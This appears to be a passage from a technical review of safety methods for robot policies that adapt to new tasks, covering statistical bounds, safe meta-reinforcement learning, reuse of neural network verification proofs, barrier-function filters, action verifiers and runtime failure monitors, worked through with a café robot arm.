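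The same inequality applies to the vendor's 95%. A shift of B = 0.082 would allow the failure rate to rise from 5% to about 16%. If all the owner's tasks come from a category that makes up 5% of the vendor's population, and are typical of that category, then B is ln 20, or 3.0, and the failure rate could be 100%. If the vendor's population contains no crockery, the divergence is infinite and the inequality does not limit the failure rate.

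The owner can't easily measure B herself, because she would have to know both populations. The vendor could instead sample from the tasks that cafés request, use demonstrations recorded by café staff, and report a separate result for crockery. Showing a failure rate below 5% for crockery alone would again take 59 independent tasks without a failure.

### Safety while the robot is still learning

The guarantees so far concern the policy that results from adaptation. Meta-reinforcement learning also needs guarantees for the policies that the robot tries while adapting.

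Researchers usually state the safety requirement with a constrained Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Each step earns a reward r and incurs a cost c. The aim is to find a policy that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

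where E is the average over rollouts, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and d is the cost limit. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

The limit applies to average cost. If a rollout in which the arm hits a hand has a total cost of 1 and every other rollout has a total cost of 0, a limit of 0.1 allows a hit in one rollout out of ten. Three recent methods differ in what they average over and in which policies must meet the limit.

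*A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives guarantees that are averaged over a series of tasks, which arrive one at a time. Within a task, the robot changes its policy to earn more reward as long as the constraints hold. When it breaks a constraint, it changes the policy to reduce the violation instead. After each task, the method adjusts the size of the learning steps and moves the starting policy for the next task closer to the policy just learned, giving more weight to states the robot visited often. If the tasks have similar solutions, the robot soon starts each new task close to a good policy.

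The guarantee bounds the average amount, across tasks, by which the learned policies exceed their constraint limits. With M learning steps per task, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, and it is smaller when the tasks are more alike. Because the bound is on an average, a policy that stays below its limit in one task can offset one that exceeds it in another. The guarantee also applies only to the policy at the end of each task's training, not to the policies the robot tried during training.

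One assumption is that the starting policy gives every action at least some minimum probability in every state, so that the robot can explore. This would be especially hard to accept near people, because the possible actions of a robot arm next to someone's hand include moving into the hand.

Khattar and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on a grid with holes to avoid (Frozen Lake), a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), and two simulated bodies (Half-Cheetah and Humanoid). On Frozen Lake and Acrobot, the method reached higher rewards and lower constraint violations sooner than other ways of choosing a starting policy, and on Acrobot its violations fell to zero. Starting from a policy trained on a different Acrobot task brought high rewards but did not satisfy both constraints.

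*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) requires every policy used during adaptation to meet the constraint on the new task. Most of the method runs in a simulator beforehand. It samples many tasks and keeps a smaller set, chosen so that almost any new task will closely resemble one of them. It then learns a nearly optimal policy for each task in the set, and one cautious policy that satisfies the constraint in all of them with a margin.

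On the real task, the robot starts with the cautious policy. The method then picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward. At the start of each rollout, it randomly chooses whether the robot runs the candidate or the cautious policy. If the measured rewards and costs disagree with the predictions from training, the method discards the candidate and picks another. If they agree, it raises the probability of choosing the candidate until the robot runs it in almost every rollout.

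The guarantee applies to the mixture's average, not to each rollout. Ni and Kamgarpour score each step between −1 and 1 for safety, and a positive total means the constraint holds. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the cautious policy has an average total of 1. Ignoring estimation error, the method first gives the candidate a share of 1/21. Even if the candidate has the worst possible total, −10, the mixture averages (20 × 1 − 10)/21, or about 0.48, and satisfies the constraint. But in one rollout out of 21, the arm would run the candidate and break the constraint at every step.

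The method assumes that the real task comes from the same population as the simulated ones, and that a single cautious policy can satisfy the constraint in every possible task. The guarantee can fail with probability up to 26δ + 9δ ln C, where C measures how many representative tasks are needed to cover most of the population. If C is 1,000 and δ is 0.001, this limit is about 9%, and the training algorithm starts by sampling about 48 million simulated tasks.

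The number of real rollouts also grows with C, and Ni and Kamgarpour prove that no method can do substantially better in the hardest cases. C can grow quickly when tasks vary in many ways. If ten tasks cover the range of mug weights, covering every combination of six such properties takes a million tasks.

The experiment used a simulated seven-by-seven grid. The method reportedly satisfied the constraint throughout and learned more efficiently than three other methods designed for safe exploration, including one that also trained on earlier tasks. This result supports the theory but is little evidence of how the method would perform on a robot arm with cameras.

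In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) argue that constraints that only have to hold on average still let a robot enter unsafe states. They count a rollout as safe only if every state in it is safe, and they estimate the probability that the robot will never enter an unsafe state.

This probability depends on what the robot knows about the task as well as on its physical state. Suppose a mug is equally likely to be sturdy or fragile, and a firm grip always breaks a fragile one. If the robot grips it firmly straight away, it has a 50% chance of staying safe. If a light touch can reveal which kind of mug it is without breaking it, the robot can touch it first, choose a suitable grip, and stay safe every time. The arm and the mug are in the same position before and after the touch, but afterward the robot knows which grip is safe.

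Li and colleagues therefore define an information state s, which combines the physical state with a belief b, the probability of each possible task given everything observed so far. Bayes' rule updates the belief after each observation. The best achievable probability of staying safe after action u satisfies

Q(s, u) = g(s) Σ Pr(o | s, u) V(s′), with V(s) = maxᵤ Q(s, u).

Here g(s) is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if it isn't, the sum runs over possible next observations o, and s′ is the resulting information state. In the mug example, Q is 0.5 for the firm grip and 1 for the light touch. The method uses learned estimates of these values to train the policy and to replace actions that look too dangerous.

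The theory's guarantees don't carry over to the learned estimates. The proofs assume exact beliefs and finite sets of tasks and actions, while the practical method approximates the beliefs and safety values with neural networks. The method also learns a discounted safety probability, because repeated updates of the undiscounted version may not converge to a unique answer. The discounted value is the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time. If the chance of stopping is 1% after each step, an arm that always hits a hand at step 200 still scores 0.87, because most rollouts stop before then. Late collisions matter when loading a mug, because the task ends with the arm at the rack, where people are likely to reach.

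Li and colleagues report that their method was effective on widely used meta-reinforcement-learning benchmarks. Such benchmarks are normally simulated, so these results are not evidence about safety around people.

The method also requires the training population to include the task the robot faces. Bayes' rule multiplies the current probability of each task by how well that task predicts the new observation. If a hand in the rack has zero probability in the training population, its probability stays at zero no matter how often the arm touches one.

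## Formal proofs and how to reuse them after an update

A formal proof covers every input in a chosen set, unlike a statistical guarantee, which covers only the population of tasks it was derived for. To prove something about a neural network, an engineer specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. A program called a verifier then searches for a proof that the network's output f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. The verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or run out of time before doing either.

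### A proof for two neurons

Suppose a tiny network sets the speed at which the café's gripper moves sideways towards a mug. Its input x is the mug's position in centimetres, negative if the mug is to the left of the gripper. Its output y is a speed in centimetres per second:

h₁ = max(0, −2x), h₂ = max(0, x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The neurons h₁ and h₂ apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The owner wants the speed to stay at or below 12 for every mug position from 5 cm left to 3 cm right.

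A verifier can pass this whole range of positions through the network at once. If x is between −5 and 3, then −2x is between −6 and 10, so h₁ is between 0 and 10. Similarly, h₂ is between 0 and 3. Adding the two ranges gives a range for y of 0 to 13, which does not prove the property.

No mug would produce a speed of 13, because h₁ reaches 10 only at x = −5 and h₂ reaches 3 only at x = 3. The calculation ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. This can only make the calculated range too wide, so a range that stays below 12 proves that the speed does too, but a range that goes above 12 may be a false alarm.

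Splitting the positions at x = −1 removes the false alarm. For mugs between −5 and −1, h₁ is between 2 and 10 and h₂ is 0, so y is at most 10. For mugs between −1 and 3, h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ at most 3, so y is at most 5. The two parts cover every position, so the property holds. If the limit had been 9, splitting could not have given a proof, because x = −5 would have been a counterexample. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) uses the same ranges in a worked example.

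Branch and bound automates this procedure. The verifier computes a bound, splits the problem if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats this on each part until it has proved them all or found a counterexample. Splitting the input works well when the network has only a few inputs but not when it takes a camera image with thousands of pixels, so for larger inputs verifiers usually split on a ReLU neuron instead. One case assumes that the value entering the ReLU is negative and the other that it isn't, and the neuron is linear in both.

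The bounds are exact once the verifier has split every neuron. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, so a usable verifier has to settle most of them in large groups.

### Reusing a proof

Suppose fine-tuning changes the weight −2 in the example to −2.1. The old proof no longer applies, but much of the work done to produce it can be reused.

One approach is to reuse the old proof's tree of cases. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) starts the new proof from the parts at which the old one ended. In the example, the verifier would skip the failed attempt on the whole range and check the two halves directly, which gives maximum speeds of 10.5 and 5.1. The paper's tool, IVAN, also removes splits that helped little the first time. In a small example from the paper, this cuts the number of bound calculations from nine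 to three. The new proof is still complete because the parts cover every case whatever the network's weights are. If a part fails, the verifier splits it further, so a large update can slow the proof but can't make it wrong.

Another approach is to do the proof before the update. Wei and Liu replace each weight with an interval and prove the property for every network whose weights lie within those intervals. If all four weights in the example may move by up to 0.1, h₁ is at most 2.1 × 5 = 10.5. The weight that multiplies it is at most 1.1, so the speed is at most 11.55. After an update, a program only has to check that each weight is still in its interval. Wider intervals allow larger updates but loosen the bound. If the weights could move by 0.2, the speed could reach 13.2 and the proof would fail.

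Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, instead store the range that the first proof established for each layer. Suppose that for mugs on the left, the stored range for h₁ goes up to 11, which leaves some slack. With the new weight, h₁ reaches only 10.5, so the first layer passes. If the weight after it has become 1.05, the output is at most 1.05 × 11 = 11.55, so the second layer passes too. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks can run in parallel. If a layer leaves its stored range, the verifier carries the new range forward until it reaches a layer where the new range fits inside the stored one. If there is no such layer, the verifier has to start again.

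For updates to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues also prove how much the weights can change with the old tree still proving the property. For a property about a single output, this limit is the margin by which the property held divided by the largest signal entering the last layer. In the example, the margin is 12 − 10 = 2 and the largest signal is 10, so the last weights can change by 0.2 in total, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. The argument from small weight changes requires a bound of this kind.

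### How much time reuse saves

The table gives the main results.

| Method | Network | Update | Effect on proof time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused tree | Image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons | Weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits | 2.4 times faster on average |
| Reused tree | Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons | Weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits | 3.8 times faster on average |
| Interval weights and reused splits | Prediction of human motion, four layers, 100 neurons per hidden layer | Small gradient steps on all layers | 11.55 s to 0.43 s |
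| The same, plus stored results for unchanged layers | Prediction of human motion, same size | Small gradient steps on the last layer | 11.40 s to 0.12 s |
| Stored bounds | Final layers of a network that steers a model car by camera | Four successive rounds of fine-tuning | To 37.5%, 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% of the original |

IVAN's reuse of the tree helped most with hard proofs. In the best case, it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. But when Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to 10%, IVAN was slower on four of the five networks than starting the proof from scratch. They did not test fine-tuning.

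In Wei and Liu's work, the verifier proved the property for only about 94% of sampled inputs even without reusing proofs, and reuse lowered that share by less than one percentage point. A speed limit that is unproven for the remaining inputs isn't enough to protect a person's hand. Their intervals were also only about five times as wide as the largest change in a single training step. Fine-tuning on the café's demonstrations could take thousands of steps and might leave such an interval almost at once.

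Cheng and Yan's figures somewhat understate the total verification time because they count only the slowest check, as if all the checks ran in parallel. The 37.5% figure came from a network whose original proof was already quick. They kept the convolutional layers, which extract features from the camera image, fixed during fine-tuning and verified only the layers after them.

Reuse works best when the updated network behaves much as it did before. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) encodes the network and the negation of the property as a set of equations and inequalities. If these have no solution, the property holds. After an update, the tool checks whether the contradictions found in the earlier proof remain. The paper reports speed-ups of several orders of magnitude in some cases where the property held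 before and after the update. In the cases where reuse was slower than verifying from scratch, a small change in weights had substantially changed the network's behaviour. The owner wants her demonstrations to change the arm's behaviour, so she should expect smaller savings than these studies found for rounding or minor corrections.

The engineer also has to check that the property proved for the old policy is still the right one for the new task. When a robot switches from handling plates to handling mugs, a speed limit still applies, but a rule against tilting objects does not.

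With in-context adaptation, the recorded demonstration is an input to the policy, so the old proof covers a new recording only if the input set X included it. A proof for every possible recording would never need an update, but X would have to contain every video that fits in the input window.

### Restricting what adaptation can change

The vendor could also use interval weights to limit adaptation. It could prove a property for a whole interval of weights before selling the robot, and the adaptation program could reject any update that leaves the interval. The proof would then cover every adapted policy in advance, but some tasks may need weights outside the interval.

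The drone controller Neural-Fly restricts adaptation even more. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, trained a neural network on 12 minutes of flight data from six wind conditions. The network takes the drone's motion as input and outputs features φ. The controller then predicts the force of the wind as φâ, the sum of these features weighted by coefficients â. During flight the network stays fixed, and the controller adjusts only â, using both the drone's distance from its intended path and the error in the predicted force.

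A simplified case with one feature shows how a proof can cover coefficients that keep changing. Let e be the drone's speed error in one direction, let a be the true coefficient for the current wind, and let c = a − â be the error in the estimate. For a drone of unit mass, the controller pushes back against the speed error with strength k and cancels the predicted wind force, so the error changes at the rate

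de/dt = −ke + cφ.

If the controller updates â at the rate γφe, where γ sets the speed of learning, then c changes at the rate −γφe. Now consider the quantity V = e² + c²/γ, which combines both errors. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = 2e(−ke + cφ) − 2cφe = −2ke².

The terms that contain φ cancel, so the combined error never grows, no matter what features the neural network outputs or how wrong the first estimate was. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function.

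This simplified proof assumes a steady wind whose force is exactly aφ, and a controller that acts without delay. If the features miss part of the force, the missed part keeps the error from shrinking to zero. The full design also assumes that different winds share the same features and differ only in a few coefficients. O'Connell and colleagues limit how sharply the network's output can change with its input to establish stability and robustness.

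"Neural-Fly" reports a stronger guarantee than the simplified version gives. The error shrinks exponentially, by a constant proportion per unit of time, and the controller tolerates imperfect learning. Many earlier adaptive controllers were guaranteed to converge exponentially only if the flight kept providing information about every coefficient, which might require shaking the drone on purpose. Neural-Fly's guarantee doesn't have this condition.

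The flights took place in a wind tunnel, with winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, and outdoors. Neural-Fly followed its path 66% better on average than a standard nonlinear controller, and 42% and 35% better than two adaptive ones. It flew the drone through gates only slightly wider than the drone itself, and it lost little accuracy when its features came from another drone. These results show that such a limited form of adaptation can still be useful in a hard control problem.

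The guarantee covers only how accurately the drone follows a path, so it would still hold if the path led into a person. A similar controller might help the café's arm carry a full mug, a task for which RoboAda's corrections come with no proof of stability. It could not teach the arm to turn a mug over, because the coefficients only rescale and combine effects that the features already describe. Training only a small LoRA correction is not an equivalent restriction, because its weights act inside a nonlinear network. The output is then no longer a simple weighted sum, so the cancellation above no longer works.

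### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers at a yearly competition, most recently in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the problems, and the largest network in them was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The VLA that Syed and colleagues adapted on the xArm-7 has 7.5 billion weights, about 54 times as many.

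The gap is wider for networks designed like VLAs, which generally use transformers. A transformer's internal operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. The competition's two image-classifying transformers had 68,000 to 76,000 weights, about a hundred-thousandth as many as the VLA. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow so that verification would be feasible, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The organisers set these networks as problems, and a verifier may time out on them.

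The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its number of inputs as well as its number of weights. One benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input range into small pieces. A VLA takes several camera images and an instruction, which is too many inputs for this method.

A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, because a false proof is worse than none. An AI coding assistant, Claude Code, largely built the second-place tool over two months. Even a correct verifier may assume exact arithmetic, while the robot's computer rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that rounding can change the verdict on inputs very close to the limit, so the owner should prefer a proof with some margin.

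### Describing a hand in pixels

Even a verifier that could handle a whole VLA would need a precise description of X. For the property "do not hit a hand", X should contain every image in which a hand is near the arm. Nobody can write this set as a list of conditions on pixel values, because hands vary in size, colour and posture, and may be gloved or half hidden behind a mug.

Most proofs about images instead use a set that is easy to write down. They take one photograph and allow each pixel to change by up to a small amount. In the competition's transformer benchmark, the limit is 1/255 of the brightness scale. This covers faint noise, but moving a hand sideways by even one pixel can change the pixels along its edge by far more. A proof around one photograph of a hand in the rack would not cover the same hand a centimetre to the left.

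Wei and Liu conclude that verifying a network in advance for every possible image is impossible. They propose verifying it while it runs, checking images close to the current one at each step. In their test on an image classifier, the picture dimmed slightly at each step. Even when the verifier reused its earlier splits, verifying one step took 36.9 seconds on average, far too long for a robot arm that needs its next action within a fraction of a second.

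Cheng and Yan describe X using the network's internal features instead of pixels. They recorded the smallest and largest value of each feature over their whole dataset and added a buffer. These ranges form a simple box that the verifier can work with. But the box isn't defined in terms of hands, so it may include combinations of features that no real image produces and leave out images of a hand in an unusual position.

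Another method puts an image-generating network in front of the one being verified. In one competition benchmark, the generator takes the distance to a car ahead and four numbers that describe the surroundings, so X has only five dimensions. It draws the corresponding picture, and the second network estimates the distance from it. The engineer can then state the property in terms of distance. If the car is within a certain range, the estimate must fall within a slightly wider range. For the café, a generator could turn a hand's position into an image of the rack.

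The proof would then cover only the images that the generator can produce. If it never produces a gloved hand, the property could fail for every image of one. In the car benchmark, the images are at most 64 by 64 pixels, and a real photograph will rarely match a generated one exactly. Someone would have to show through testing that the generator's images resemble the café camera's, and that evidence would be statistical.

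The output side of the property is difficult too. A collision with a hand usually results from many actions, so a proof about a single action can't rule it out. A proof for the closed loop needs a model of how the arm responds to commands and assumptions about how hands move.

### Proving something smaller

These limits matter less if the proof doesn't have to cover the VLA. Suppose the VLA proposes a speed v, and a small program between the VLA and the motors sends them u = min(v, s(d)), where d is the distance to the nearest hand and s(d) is the highest speed allowed at that distance. Then u never exceeds s(d), whatever v is. The proof takes one line and applies to a policy of any size. It also still holds after every adaptation, because adapting the policy changes only v.

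Verifiers can handle more complex components of this kind, including small neural networks. In the competition, the collision-avoidance networks for aircraft have five inputs and about 13,000 weights. In another benchmark, with only 275 weights, the verifier must confirm that a Lyapunov function decreases when a neural controller flies a simplified drone. A small network trained to approximate the physics computes the drone's motion, so the proof applies to that approximation.

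This approach does not cover the measurement of d, which is the hard part. If a camera-based detector misses a hand, the program receives a large distance and allows full speed, as the proof permits. An engineer can allow for measurement error in the proof, for instance by assuming the measured distance is never more than three centimetres too large, but only trials can show how often that assumption holds.

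Those trials are easier to reuse than trials of the policy. If the owner keeps the detector fixed when she teaches the arm a new task, months of evidence about it can still apply to the adapted policy. She would have to check whether the new task changes what the camera sees, because a detector that found every hand above a stack of plates may miss one behind a rack full of mugs.

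## Checking actions before and during execution

The one-line program that caps the arm's speed near a hand is a safety filter, which replaces or alters any action that would break a stated constraint. Two other components can check a policy's actions while the robot works. An action verifier scores several actions that the policy proposes and picks one. A runtime monitor tracks the rollout and stops the robot or calls a person if failure looks likely.

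Suppose the café's arm is about to lower a mug onto the rim of the rack. A verifier could pick a different proposal that clears the rim, if the policy has made one. A filter that limits speed near people would not react, because no hand is nearby. A monitor could raise an alarm if the situation looks unlike earlier successful rollouts, but someone would then have to move the mug.

### Choosing among proposed actions

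Many VLAs use random numbers to generate actions, so running the policy several times on the same image gives several proposals. A verifier helps if it recognises a good proposal more reliably than the policy produces one.

*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoVer, a verifier that checks whether an action fits the instruction. One part turns the camera image and the instruction into a list of numbers, another does the same for the action, and the score is the similarity between the lists. Robot datasets rarely include labelled wrong actions, so for each recorded situation, the researchers trained CoVer to score the action taken there higher than actions from other situations.

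CoVer uses a separate AI model to write eight wordings of the instruction before the robot moves. At each decision, the policy proposes five actions per wording. CoVer picks the wording whose actions score best on average, then the best-scoring action for that wording. In simulations with deliberately awkward instructions, CoVer raised the success rate of the vision-language-action model π0 by 16 percentage points on familiar tasks and 31 points in unfamiliar, cluttered scenes. Fine-tuning π0 on reworded instructions raised it by only 2.5 points on the familiar tasks. In two tasks on a physical arm, CoVer beat the comparison policies by 30 and 60 points.

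A verifier can't pick a good action that the policy never proposes. On a simulated block-stacking task where π0.5 never succeeded, adding CoVer raised the success rate to only 0.7%. CoVer also has no way to reject all 40 proposals, so the robot executes the highest-scoring one even when all of them are bad. Generating proposals also takes time. Kwok and colleagues measured 63 milliseconds for one proposal and its check, and 873 milliseconds for 32 proposals. A robot hand moving at one metre per second travels 87 centimetres in 873 milliseconds.

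Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied policies adapted from five demonstrations per task. Such policies often reach for the right object but miss it slightly. Their method, VGAS, learns to predict how well the task will go after each proposed group of actions, and picks the group with the best predicted outcome. In simulation on LIBERO, it raised the average success rate from 39.8% to 49.0%.

A verifier trained on so few demonstrations can easily overrate a bad action, and picking the highest-scoring action favours those mistakes. VGAS therefore trains the verifier to give lower scores to actions further from the demonstration. If the demonstrated actions A have an estimated value y, the target for nearby actions A′ is y − β‖A′ − A‖², where β sets how fast the score falls with distance. Without this part of the training, the success rate fell to 36.4%, lower than with no verifier.

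In *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the verifier estimates the probability that a proposed action is acceptable. If the probability is too low, the policy proposes another action. On LIBERO, this raised a VLA's average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%, while picking proposals at random gave no consistent gain. Each check took about 184 milliseconds.

Pre-VLA would need changes before it could protect people. It doesn't check the first 20 steps of a rollout, and after five rejections the robot executes the rejected proposal with the highest predicted value. In rollouts that ended in failure, it approved 52% of proposals on average. The researchers trained it on about 1.2 million groups of five actions, while ten demonstrations of 200 steps would provide only 400, all from successful attempts.

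A verifier can also work without task-specific training. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, Zhang and Shah (2026) have a general AI model draw a path for the gripper on the first camera image. The verifier then favours proposals that stay close to the path. This check takes under a millisecond. But the path stays fixed for the whole rollout, so it would not change if a hand later appeared on it.

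### Slowing down near a wall

Safety filters often use a control barrier function. This is a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger, chosen so that the robot always has some action that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The condition lets h shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. When the policy's action breaks the condition, the filter sends the closest action that satisfies it.

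For example, suppose an arm is moving straight towards a wall at a distance h. The policy outputs a speed r, the filter sends a speed u, and the arm is assumed to take up the new speed at once. The distance shrinks at rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ αh, and the filter sends u = min(r, αh). With α = 2 per second, the filter limits the arm to 100 centimetres per second when it is 50 centimetres from the wall, 20 when it is 10 away, and 2 when it is 1 away. The arm never reaches the wall, even if the policy outputs full speed throughout.

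A real arm moving at speed v, with a maximum braking rate of b, needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. A better choice is therefore h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, so that h is the space left after an emergency stop. The condition then limits the arm's acceleration towards the wall to at most −b + αbh/v. With b = 2 metres per second squared and a speed of 1 metre per second, an emergency stop takes 25 centimetres. At one metre from the wall, the arm may speed up. At 50 centimetres it must brake at no less than half its maximum rate, and at 25 centimetres it must brake as hard as it can.

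The filter works with any policy, but a new task can invalidate it. For example, if the arm now has to carry a heavy tray, it might be able to brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared. If it began an emergency stop 25 centimetres from the wall, it would hit the wall at half a metre per second.

People are harder to avoid than walls because people move. If a hand may approach at up to 50 centimetres per second, the simpler condition becomes u ≤ αh − 50. With α = 2, the arm has to stop when the hand is 25 centimetres away and retreat when it is closer. If the rack blocks the retreat, no action satisfies the condition, and the guarantee no longer holds.

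### Filters on learned representations

These calculations need a measured distance. Nobody can write a formula in camera pixels for "this mug is about to slip", and Sun and colleagues note that barrier methods scale badly to inputs with so many dimensions. A filter can instead learn h by training a neural network on examples of safe and unsafe situations. The network takes the internal representation of the scene from a policy or world model and outputs a safety score. Li and colleagues replace dangerous actions using learned safety values that work in a similar way.

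A learned filter can cover hazards such as spilling, but the barrier condition only keeps the learned score positive. That score may be high in a dangerous situation unlike any in the training data, and a second learned model has to predict how each action will change it. If the score were never too high by more than ε, the filter could allow for the error by requiring a score of at least ε. But tests can only estimate how often the error stays within ε, and only in conditions like those tested.

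*Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a learned check to decide when to run checks that need more computation. A small network, trained on successful rollouts, predicts from the policy's internal signals which object the arm is about to grasp. The system runs further safety measures if this is the wrong object or if another quick check finds a problem. In simulation, this improved running time by up to 40% compared with a system that didn't adapt its checks. This figure doesn't measure safety. The method also assumes that the policy's weights stay fixed. After fine-tuning, the same internal signals could correspond to a different object.

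### Setting an alarm threshold

A runtime monitor computes a score throughout a rollout, with higher values when failure looks more likely, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using successful rollouts. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Record n successful rollouts and note the highest score in each.
2. Choose the largest acceptable false-alarm rate, δ, meaning the share of successful rollouts that trigger an alarm.
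3. Set the threshold at the kth smallest of the n highest scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up.

With 19 rollouts and δ = 5%, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest score from those rollouts. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding all the others and causing a false alarm.

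With ten rollouts, the lowest false-alarm rate this method can guarantee is 1 in 11, or 9.1%. For δ = 5%, the threshold would be the 11th smallest of ten scores, which does not exist, so only a monitor that never raises an alarm would meet the requirement. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% requires at least 99 successful rollouts. These rates are averages over possible sets of calibration rollouts. With one set of ten, an owner can be 95% confident only that the monitor's false-alarm rate is below 26%.

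The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. A 5% false-alarm rate also doesn't mean that 95% of alarms are correct, because the rate is the share of successful rollouts that trigger an alarm. Suppose the mug policy fails in 10% of rollouts and the monitor catches 80% of the failures. Out of 1,000 rollouts, there would be 80 correct alarms, 45 false alarms and 20 missed failures.

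### Failure detectors for VLAs

*SAFE* (2025) introduced a failure detector that is trained on many tasks and then monitors the policy on others. It uses the observation that a VLA's internal signals look similar across tasks when it is failing. A small network, trained on both successful and failed rollouts, converts these signals into a failure score in less than a millisecond per step.

One measure of such a detector is how often it gives a failed rollout a higher score than a successful one, where chance would give 50%. In simulation, the better version of SAFE averaged 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on tasks new to the detector, where the best rival averaged 74%. On the physical robot, some alarms came only after an object had slipped out of the gripper, which would be too late to keep a fragile object from breaking.

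Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, developed FIPER, which predicts failures without needing examples of them. One of its two signals is whether the camera image is unfamiliar. To measure this, FIPER uses a network trained on successful rollouts to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. When the two networks' outputs differ, the image is probably unlike those in the successful rollouts.

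The second signal is how much the policy's proposed actions scatter. FIPER measures whether they form clear groups rather than how far apart they are, because a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may propose two very different actions and still be working correctly. Neither signal is a reliable warning on its own, so FIPER raises an alarm only when both are high.

The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated and two physical tasks. The table shows how the results depended on the alarm rule.

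| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful rollouts without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals high, conformal threshold | 72% | 84% |
| Both signals high, simpler threshold without a guarantee | 91% | 65% |
| Either signal high, conformal threshold | 98% | 18% |

The second rule gave the best overall result on Römer and colleagues' preferred measure, which also rewards early alarms. But it would interrupt more than a third of successful rollouts. Even the first rule interrupted 16%, although the researchers had set limits of 1% to 10%. They had deliberately altered some test scenes, for example by changing the block size, and the guarantee doesn't cover such changes. They also used the same successful rollouts to train the detector and set its thresholds, which, strictly speaking, violates the guarantee's assumptions.

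Several 2026 papers try to improve on these detectors. *SAFECAST* (2026) extends SAFE to changed conditions by using contrasting examples in training and calibration. *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to locate the moment when a failure begins. *VLAConf* (2026) separates whether a situation resembles successful demonstrations from how likely the robot is to succeed. *CalVLA* (2026) trains the policy to output a confidence estimate. This method detected failures better than several alternatives, but lowered average task success and was not clearly better than a simple separate detector.

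Identifying the type of failure is harder still. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested two versions of a detector on physical tasks. They identified the correct type 54% and 57% of the time on familiar tasks, but only 22% and 16% of the time on unfamiliar ones, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Calibration used 158 to 209 labelled rollouts, more than half of them failures.

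### Asking a person before acting

A robot can also ask for help before anything goes wrong. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), the policy proposes ten motions. A world model predicts the result of each, and an AI model describes the results in words. A verifier then estimates how likely each description is to match the instruction, with "none of the above" as another option.

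Conformal calibration sets a cutoff on these probabilities, and what the robot does next depends on which options pass it:

- If only one motion passes, the robot executes it.
- If several options pass, the robot asks the user a question, such as which bin to use.
- If only "none of the above" passes, the robot asks a person to correct its movement. The corrections then train a small addition to the policy.

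The researchers calibrated the system on 80 scenarios, aiming to include every correct option in at least 85% of cases. They then tested a physical arm on putting a cup into one of two bins, with 20 clear instructions and 20 ambiguous ones. On the ambiguous instructions, the policy alone succeeded 35% of the time. Adding an uncalibrated verifier raised this to 50%. The calibrated system, which could ask questions, reached 65%, and training on the corrections raised success to 80%. Each increase was only three trials, but success also rose at each stage in a second physical task.

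An 85% target may be acceptable for choosing a bin, but not for avoiding a person's hand. The guarantee also assumes that the descriptions match what would really happen, but world models often predict contact incorrectly.

### Recalibrating after adaptation

Yuan and colleagues recalibrated their verifier after training the policy on the corrections, because the policy's proposals had changed. The café owner would have to do the same after each adaptation, and testing eighty scenarios by hand would take her at least 5.4 hours.

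Her ten demonstrations can't replace these rollouts, because conformal calibration needs successful rollouts of the adapted policy, and a person controlled the robot in the demonstrations. She could compute the monitor's scores on the recorded images, but the policy has just trained on those images, so the scores would probably be lower than on new ones. A threshold based on them could be too low and cause constant false alarms.

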